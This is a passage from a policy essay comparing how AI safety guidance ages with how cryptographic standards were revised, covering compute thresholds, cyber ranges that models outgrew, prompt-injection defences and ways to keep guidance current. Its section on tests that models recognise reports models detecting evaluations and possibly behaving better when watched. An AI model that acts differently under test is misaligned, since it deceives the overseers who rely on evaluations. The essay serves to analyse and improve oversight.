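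Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich built a similar system in 2025. It completed 77% of a set of office tasks with guarantees against certain attacks, compared with 84% for the same kind of system without protection. The loss is modest, but the guarantees cover only what the model is allowed to do, and a user still has to write or approve the rules.

### Thresholds based on training compute

Lawmakers want the strictest rules to apply to the most capable models, but capability is hard to define in a statute, so they have used the number of arithmetic operations in training instead. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a *systemic risk*, which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

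For a language model's main training run, the number of operations is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of *tokens*, or pieces of text, in the training data. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and another four to work out how the parameters should change.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024. The model used 37 billion parameters for each token and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

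6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

or about a third of the EU threshold. In DeepSeek's tests V3 was roughly level with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's figure, so the comparison is not conclusive, but V3 is the best candidate for the first published break of the 10^25 line.

Evidence against the higher threshold of 10^26 operations came from Anthropic, a developer whose models it was supposed to cover. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote on 4 December that most Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than this. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these included models that set new performance records. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says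 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stated that relying on this threshold alone had already left an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face outside the rules.

Kaplan's statement covers "most" models and may not include the largest. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that the Mythos and Fable models could still have used more than 10^26. The figure includes the later stages of training, so Anthropic has not lowered it by counting only the first stage.

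A fixed threshold covers less over time because developers find ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the number needed for a given level of ability after t years is

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

If the number of operations needed for an ability falls by a factor of 3 each year (g = 3), an ability that once took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 after two years and one month. At g = 6, the same drop would take only 15 months.

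### Who can change the thresholds

The European Commission can change the EU threshold through a *delegated act*, which lets it adjust details of a law without passing a new one. The AI Act requires the Commission to do this when better algorithms or hardware make the threshold out of date. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on other evidence, such as its capabilities or number of users.

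California's threshold is harder to change because only the Legislature can amend the law's definitions. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature every year on whether to update them. The law includes no general power to add a capable model that falls below the threshold.

A missed model therefore matters more in California, where it automatically escapes some duties, such as the report a developer must publish when it releases a frontier model. In the EU, officials can still catch it if they notice it. The Commission also gained stronger enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

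Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, the figure in the draft federal bill it has circulated to lawmakers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in October that the draft would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported a further objection, that compliance costs would favour the richest laboratories. Sacks put leading models at about 10^27 FLOPs, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

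Four days after Sacks made that second argument, Kaplan's article showed that some leading models use less than a tenth of that figure. The point about small companies is stronger, since startups will reach 10^25 as computing gets cheaper. But a law can exempt them by size, and SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

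Basing limits on another single number instead of compute might not help. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning.

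### Tests that models outgrow

AISI tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks in simulated computer networks. One of these networks, The Last Ones, imitates a small, poorly defended company. Attacking it requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average.

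AISI reported the first break of the range and warned in the same report that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished the range in six of ten attempts and also beat Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial system that no earlier model had beaten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

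AISI spent five months working with a security firm to build Zero Energy, a harder cyber range that followed many recommended defensive practices and had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, had succeeded in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer" (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

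Zero Energy can still rank models by the time and money they need to succeed. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. But the test can no longer support the claim that a new model is too weak to break into a well-run network, which is what a developer needs from such a test before release.

The useful life of a test depends on how fast models improve. AISI measures this by the length of cybersecurity task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. If that length doubles every d months, a test built around tasks k times as long as today's models can manage will last

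T = d × log₂ k

months. In November 2025 AISI put d at eight months, and by February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A test eight times beyond current ability would last 24 months at the first rate and 14 at the second. If it took five months to build, it would be in use for only nine of those 14. Newer models have since improved faster than AISI projected.

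Evaluators have difficulty measuring models that approach the upper limit of their tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on reproducing published research, where model scores rose from about 20% to near the maximum in 15 months. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours, and said this was close to the most it could measure without new tasks.

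### Tests that models recognise

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. This affects tests of conduct, such as whether a model deceives its user, more than tests of skill.

In March 2024, an Anthropic employee gave an early public example of a model suspecting it was being tested. Claude 3 Opus had searched a pile of documents for one odd sentence about pizza toppings, found it, and added that someone might have put it there as a test. In May 2025, researchers measured this ability on 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. OpenAI's November 2026 safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, recorded more signs that the model knew when it was being tested.

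Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, recognises a share r of them, and otherwise misbehaves at its true rate m. The test will then measure

m′ = (1 − r) × m

If a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in all of them, a measured misbehaviour rate of 1% means a true rate of 5%. This is a worst case, because a model that recognises a test does not always act differently. Researchers do not know precisely what share of tests any model recognises. The International AI Safety Report, which about 30 governments support, warned in February 2026 that such recognition had become more common. The warning came 23 months after the pizza example, but that example was an anecdote, and only the 2025 study measured the problem.

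| Measure | First published break | First official warning | Latest position, December 2026 | Document that fixes the latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defences against prompt injection | 12 September 2022 | August 2023, after 11 months | Advice since December 2025, after 3 years 3 months, to expect some attacks to succeed | David C |
| EU threshold, 10^25 | 26 December 2024 | None known | No known change after 1 year 11 months | AI Act |
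| California threshold, 10^26 | 4 December 2026 | None known | No known change | SB 53 |
| AISI's small test network | April 2026 | Same report | Harder range in use by November 2026, after 7 months | Constantin |
| Tests of conduct | March 2024 | February 2026, after 1 year 11 months | No agreed replacement | International AI Safety Report |

### Where the comparison with cryptography holds

Language models are coming into wide use despite a known weakness, prompt injection, just as WEP did despite its known flaws. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after websites had put databases behind millions of forms. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

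Designers' own tests have also been unreliable in both fields. WEP's checksum caught accidental errors but not deliberate changes, much as a filter can stop familiar attacks but miss one designed to evade it.

AI measures differ from hash functions such as SHA-1 in what counts as a failure. Anyone can confirm that SHA-1 gives the same hash for the two PDF files Google published in 2017, and no later test can change that. A single successful prompt injection shows only that a filter's failure rate is above zero, which its maker has usually admitted. The rate matters because an attacker can try many times. A filter that stops 99% of attacks would let through at least one of 100 independent attempts about 63% of the time. To reduce that chance to one in 10,000, as calculated for guessing texted codes, it would have to stop 99.9999% of attacks. Confirming that rate would take about three million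 trials without a failure, and the result would hold only for the kinds of attack tested.

Cryptographers can calculate failure rates from the design of a cipher, as with RC4 in web traffic. The evidence about a language model comes from testing, and a skilled attacker may find a method that the testers never tried. A developer can still make a claim precise enough to refute, such as the attack success rate under a particular adaptive test. Published attack success rates were near zero for several of the defences that failed in 2025, and later results contradicted them.

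Another difference is that a broken AI safety measure may have no replacement. Most of the older controls already had one when researchers broke them. Developers have only partial defences against prompt injection, and withdrawing those would leave users worse off. The closest precedent is text-message codes, which NIST still permits under conditions. Guidance on prompt injection could easily remain similar, with conditions on where developers may use a model and no end date.

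Evidence that a defence works or fails can also become outdated with each new model. Cryptographers' results about AES accumulate because the cipher is the same on every computer, but a defence that fails with one AI model may work better or worse with its successor, and the new model may recognise tests that its predecessor did not. The median revision lag in the older cases was four years and nine months, long enough for Anthropic to release about eight generations of Claude Mythos at its 2026 pace.

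## Ways to keep AI safety guidance current

Standards bodies can keep their guidance current by deciding sooner that a control has failed, or by making the control easier to replace. Cryptography, aviation and medicine have several methods for this. Most of these methods have a counterpart in AI, but few standards bodies or regulators have adopted one.

### How often guidance is out of date

Suppose that a control stays sound for m months on average after a standards body recommends it, and that the body takes L months to change its guidance after a break. The body then recommends a new control and the cycle starts again. Over many cycles, the share of the time in which the guidance recommends a broken control is

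L / (m + L)

NIST put SHA-1 into its standard in 1995. The first break was published ten years later, and NIST deprecated SHA-1 for signatures about six years after that. SHA-1 therefore had a published break for about 6 of the 16 years between its adoption and its deprecation, or 37.5% of the time.

AI safety measures may not last as long. If a test or filter works for eight months and the guidance takes 24 months to change, the guidance recommends a broken measure for 24 of those 32 months, or 75% of the time. Both figures are illustrative, but at the pace AISI measured in February 2026, a demanding cyberattack test would stay in use for about nine months. If officials warned users one month after the break, and users treated the warning as a change to the guidance, the share would fall to one month in nine, or 11%.

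The formula also gives the time officials have if they want to keep the share below a chosen level s:

L < m × s / (1 − s)

If advice can be out of date for at most 10% of the time, a control that lasts ten years leaves 13 months to update the guidance, which is how long NIST took to warn agencies about SHA-1 signatures. A control that lasts eight months leaves 27 days. NIST's shortest comment period is 30 days, so a formal revision would be too slow even if NIST wrote the draft immediately.

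Several of the formula's assumptions often fail. It assumes every control is sound when officials approve it, but NIST approved recovery questions after researchers had broken them, which makes m zero and the share 100%. It also assumes a sound replacement is ready, but none exists for prompt injection. The SHA-1 figure comes from a single cycle and overstates the danger, because NIST deprecated SHA-1 signatures six years before anyone produced a collision. The formula covers only the official text, so it leaves out the years people keep using a control after its withdrawal.

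Drafting time further shortens the period in which guidance is sound. If a method lasts eight months before it is broken and a standards body spends six months writing it into guidance, the guidance would be sound for only two months after publication. Even with a warning one month after each break, the guidance would recommend a broken method for a third of the time it recommended any method. If standardisation took two years, the method would be broken before publication.

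| Method | Effect on the decision | Effect on replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date set in advance | Shorter, because officials decide before the break | Shorter, because users can plan |
| Separate list of accepted methods | Shorter only if the list has a quick approval rule | Little |
| Safeguards built to be replaced | Little, though officials face less resistance | Much shorter |
| Restricted status | Shorter, because it asks less of users than a ban | Some, if users must build an alternative |
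| Agreed triggers for review | Shorter | None |
| Confidential reporting with a deadline | Shorter | Some, because developers get a head start |
| Enforcers | Little | Much shorter |

### Expiry dates

A standards body can set an end date for a control before anyone breaks it, as NIST's transition schedule does for many algorithms. Certificates work similarly, since a browser stops trusting an expired certificate even if its owner does nothing. In their NIST paper, Barker and colleagues describe key expiry as an important tool for changing algorithms, but note that certification authorities' own certificates often last for decades, which keeps old signature algorithms in use.

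*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for AI. It proposes that each document governing an AI system, such as a company policy or the standing instructions given to a model, name the events that end its validity, a time limit that applies even if none of them happens, and the person responsible for starting a review.

Under DO-330, the aviation industry's rules for software tools used in certifying aircraft, a tool's approval lapses unless the manufacturer can show that it still holds. The manufacturer can reuse an approved tool if nothing has changed. If the tool's surroundings have changed, the manufacturer must show that the new ones are equivalent, and if the tool itself has changed, the affected parts must be approved again. Zietsman applies this idea to AI governance documents, which usually remain valid until someone objects. Zietsman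 examined rules in nine regulated sectors and found none that required such a document to state when it expires.

Certificates for AI agents already expire under AIUC-1, a commercial standard written by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures such agents. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months. With tests three months apart, a break that is equally likely at any moment would come six weeks before the next test on average. A control that lasts eight months before breaking would then be broken for 1.5 of every 9.5 months, or 16% of the time.

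That figure applies only if testers already use the new attack. Sensiba, a firm provisionally accredited as an AIUC-1 auditor, says the standard itself changes quarterly. If an attack has to enter the standard before testers use it, the average wait doubles to three months and the share rises to 27%, still far below the 75% in the earlier example.

The main objection to expiry dates is that officials have to guess them. Users may treat a late date as permission to keep using a control until then, and an early date forces them to replace one that works. Dates also slip, as NIST's 2010 deadline for SHA-1 signatures did. Reviewers can also renew a control out of habit; NIST reaffirmed DES three times.

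### A list that can change faster than the standard

A standard can state a lasting requirement and list the accepted methods in a separate document. Barker and colleagues recommend this for internet protocols, so that a committee can replace an algorithm without revising the whole specification.

The IETF has gone further by moving some of this information into online registries maintained by IANA, the organisation that keeps the internet's lists of technical codes. In November 2025, *DNSSEC Cryptographic Algorithm Recommendation Update Process* (Hardaker and Kumari) moved the algorithm requirements for DNSSEC, which uses signatures to show that internet address records are genuine, from an RFC to a registry. The registry separates what software must support from what operators should use. In its initial version, operators were not to create new SHA-1 fingerprints for DNSSEC, but software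 still had to be able to check old ones. Readers of NIST's hash standard had no such list showing that SHA-1 was unfit for signatures.

The registry made the rules easier to find but hardly quicker to change. Anyone with a published specification can add an algorithm marked "MAY", which permits it without recommending it. Any other mark requires a Standards Action, a document that has gone through the full IETF process.

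The IETF banned RC4 in TLS in February 2015, but the TLS registry did not mark methods that use RC4 as discouraged until ten years and ten months later. *IANA Registry Updates for TLS and DTLS* (Salowey and Turner, 2025) made that change by adding a "D" for discouraged methods. Publication was also slow, coming about 20 months after Salowey and Turner posted a nearly complete draft in April 2024. Future changes could be faster because the IESG can now approve a "D" without a new standard.

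*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) proposes that the European standards bodies keep a repository of current tests and metrics alongside the AI Act standards. Developers could share their experience and suggest methods there, which would supplement the standards until the next official update. The paper also notes that a catalogue of AI tools run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is out of date. A repository would need staff to maintain it.

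Two other works call more generally for speed. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) asks international standards bodies to review AI safety standards at regular intervals. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) calls the technology's speed the main challenge for standard-setting and cites NIST's "Zero Drafts", early texts for standards committees to build on. These drafts could save committees some writing, but in the older cases most of the delay came before writing began.

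A list that can be updated quickly can also get too little scrutiny. Whoever can add a safeguard in a week may be able to drop or weaken one just as fast, a familiar objection to company frameworks. Also, in Europe, following the list would not give a company the legal presumption of compliance. Endorsing a safeguard and warning against one could have different approval rules. The IETF makes it easy to add an algorithm and hard to discourage one. A list of AI safeguards should probably do the opposite, with quick warnings and slow endorsements, provided that a warning does not force anyone to switch off a partial defence.

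### Safeguards built to be replaced

The IETF recommended crypto agility, the ability to replace an encryption method without rebuilding the system around it, in Housley's *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms* (2015). A decade later, on 19 December 2025, NIST published a white paper on the subject by Barker, Chen and colleagues, including Housley, and updated it in June 2026.

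The basic technique is to keep encryption out of the application:

1. The application asks a separate library to encrypt or sign something, through an interface that stays the same.
2. An administrator's policy tells the library which algorithms it may use.
3. When an algorithm fails, the administrator changes the policy. The library can then refuse to encrypt with Triple DES, for example, but still decrypt old files.
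4. The developer adds new algorithms to the library and leaves the application alone.

The interface needs room for larger keys and signatures. An RSA signature with a 3,072-bit key takes 384 bytes, while the smallest signature from its replacement, ML-DSA, takes 2,420. A gateway can handle encryption for an old system that nobody can safely alter. For chips that nobody can update, Barker and colleagues advise designers to choose conservative algorithms that should stay secure for the life of the device.

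Agility has drawbacks, because each extra option adds code and attackers can exploit the process by which two computers choose a method. The POODLE attack worked because browsers could fall back to SSL 3.0. Barker and colleagues therefore recommend protecting that negotiation from tampering and deleting algorithms once the standard disallows them. Agile design also does not guarantee a fast switch, as the move from SHA-1 to SHA-256 took ten years.

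An AI system is agile in this sense if its developer can change a safeguard without changing the rest of the system. Developers can do this with ordinary software that limits what a model may do, and with filters that check text before the model reads it. They cannot do it with behaviour trained into the model, because changing that behaviour requires more training and new tests. A model that users have downloaded resembles a chip, because its developer cannot update the copies.

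In a 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, AIUC's *Response to Consultation* recommends testing only the affected parts after a change if the company can show that the rest is unaffected. This is much harder to show for a language model than for an encryption library, because a new filter or model version can change how the whole system responds to an attack, while a new hash function does not alter how the rest of the program works.

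Developers can also buy time by using two safeguards at once, as hybrid encryption does. Suppose that each safeguard lasts m on average, that its chance of failing is the same every month, and that the two fail independently. The average time until both have failed is then

m + m/2 = 1.5m

If two safeguards each last eight months on average, together they would last 12, and guidance that takes two years to change would be out of date 67% of the time instead of 75%. The gain is smaller if one attack defeats both, which is likely with two filters trained on similar examples. Adding a second safeguard also doesn't solve the largest problem with AI agility, which is that developers may have no better safeguard to swap in.

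### Restricted status with conditions

NIST has so far applied restricted status only to login codes sent over the phone network. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) allows for restricting other login methods that become less reliable as threats change.

An agency may choose an alternative to a control it cannot use, but NIST also requires it to show that the alternative addresses the same risk. For instance, checking more personal records does not replace comparing an applicant's face with the photograph on a document, because the records do not help catch someone who has stolen a real document.

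Prompt injection defences are a good candidate for restricted status. Guidance could allow a language model to read messages from strangers only if the developer limits its powers, offers a way to do the task without the model and has a plan for replacing the defence. The first condition matches David C's advice at the NCSC, but that advice is not a formal status that a buyer or auditor can check. AIUC's submission comes closer by proposing that financial firms record whether each AI system is approved, conditionally approved, restricted, suspended, retired or due for reassessment.

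Restricted status can easily become permanent. Text-message codes have been restricted for more than nine years. A standards body could make restrictions lapse after, say, a year unless it publishes reasons for renewing them, which would also require it to check again whether an alternative exists.

### Agreed triggers for review

NIST's rules list attacks and research findings as reasons to revise a standard, but do not specify how strong the evidence must be. Someone at NIST still has to ask whether to start a review. With an agreed trigger, no one has to ask, because the standards body has already decided which evidence obliges it to start one.

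Under the US Food and Drug Administration's approach to medical software, as Zietsman describes it, a manufacturer sets out in advance how its algorithm may change and which performance results would require a new submission.

AIUC's broader list for AI systems in finance includes a new model version, different safety settings, access to new tools, wider permissions, a serious incident or near miss, and a newly discovered capability. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes requiring high-risk AI systems to have a certificate to operate. An authority could suspend or revoke the certificate after an incident, when the system changed beyond its approved scope, or when regulators changed their thresholds. Insurers and regulators would see the new status at the same time.

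These lists deal mostly with changes to one company's system. A standards body needs a trigger for evidence against a whole class of safeguards, and false alarms are the chief difficulty. Suppose the guidance calls for a review whenever a test finds that more than 10% of attacks get past a filter, and that the filter's true rate is 5%. In a test of 50 attacks, the chance of six or more successes is

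P(X ≥ 6) ≈ 3.8%

If 20 laboratories each run such a test in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.962²⁰, or about 54%. If each laboratory must confirm its result with a second test, that chance falls below 3%. The second test adds days or weeks. A filter that lets through 90% of attacks, as several did in 2025, would almost certainly set off the trigger both times.

### Confidential reports with a deadline

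Security researchers often report a fault to the manufacturer privately and publish it after a set period, which gives the manufacturer time to act but stops it from keeping the fault secret indefinitely. Google and CWI similarly held back the code for their SHA-1 collision. The cryptographic weaknesses that AI companies found in 2026 have no such public deadline.

People who find flaws in AI systems often do not know whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. Nine allowed reporters to publish their findings, eight shared reports with other organisations, and only three accepted anonymous reports. Forms had between seven and 53 fields. Recipients did not normally pass reports on, so someone who found a flaw affecting many companies' models had to file a separate report with each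 company.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and built FLARE-AI, a single form for reporting faults in AI models. The form sorts each report by type, shows only the questions that apply, and can send the report to several developers, coordinating bodies and databases. It has fields for the model's version and how the user accessed the model, because a developer often cannot reproduce a fault from the model's name alone.

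Such a form would speed up the decision only if reports also reached the people who write the guidance. Longpre and colleagues do not include standards bodies among the recipients they describe. One remedy would be to send these bodies a copy of any report that contradicts a published recommendation, with a deadline for replying.

The usual objection to deadlines is that publishing a weakness helps attackers when no fix exists. This is a serious problem for AI because a developer may be unable to fix a weakness within 90 days, or at all. Officials could name what failed and withhold the method, as with the secret cryptographic weaknesses. They could also publish the attack's success rate so that users know how far to trust the safeguard.

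### Cloud providers, insurers and government buyers

Browser makers moved websites off SHA-1 after years of official advice had failed to. A few companies are in a similar position in AI, because many organisations use models through a cloud service. Barker and colleagues explain that cloud providers maintain their own cryptographic hardware and libraries, so one update can reach every customer who uses them. Customers who run their own applications must update those themselves. An AI provider could likewise replace a filter overnight for everyone using its cloud service, but not for models that customers had downloaded.

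Insurers are a newer group that might help keep guidance current, because they can change their terms without a committee vote. In Fortune (2025), AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist compared its standard to the airbags and anti-lock brakes that earn a driver a better rate on car insurance. AI companies that pass an audit could likewise get better terms. The standard has attracted established firms. KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its AI products had passed more than 900 technical tests for the certificate, and CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reported in October that the American accountants' association, the AICPA, had partnered with AIUC on an assurance certification.

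AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies they rated also paid them. AIUC's founders reply that the company loses money if a certified agent causes a loss. That incentive is real but extends only to losses the policy covers. An insurer has little reason to care about harm to people who never make a claim, and a disaster too large for any policy would not affect its prices.

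Government buyers have the clearest record, because NIST can enforce a deadline through its validation programme, as it plans to do for SHA-1. AI has no comparable approved list. If governments created one, they would need to avoid the long queues that have delayed validation.

The main objection to relying on enforcers is that they can impose a bad rule as efficiently as a good one and have no duty to consult the people it affects.

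### The cost of frequent change

Frequent revision is expensive, especially for small firms. If each change costs a company $50,000 in legal and technical work, quarterly changes cost $200,000 a year. That is 10% of revenue for a startup that earns $2 million and 0.02% for a company that earns $1 billion. Rules can exempt small firms from the heaviest duties, as California's do, but a small firm can still run a dangerous system. Retesting only the parts of a system that a change affects would help more, because it lowers the cost for every firm.

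The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that immature AI standards could make compliance with the EU's AI Act expensive and enforcement inconsistent, undermining the legal certainty the law was supposed to provide. Constant revision could also undermine that certainty, because a company that followed earlier guidance might not know whether it still complies with the law.

US agencies already follow a policy, quoted in NIST's answers on its login guidance, that usually gives existing systems a year to comply with new guidance. Systems still in development must comply as soon as they go into service. A year is probably too long for an AI system that changes every few months, but the distinction between old and new systems would still work. A warning could take effect immediately for new systems and give owners of existing ones a fixed period to comply before they were considered at fault.

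Withdrawing a control too soon can be worse than leaving it in place. In DNSSEC, Hardaker and Kumari explain, if software stops recognising an old signature algorithm while websites still use it, it treats their records as unsigned, and users lose the protection that the weak algorithm still gave. They recommend discouraging an algorithm first and banning it once few people depend on it, unless there are strong security reasons to move faster. Similarly, if a filter stops only some prompt injections, officials can immediately tell developers not to rely on it, but leave it switched on until there is something better.
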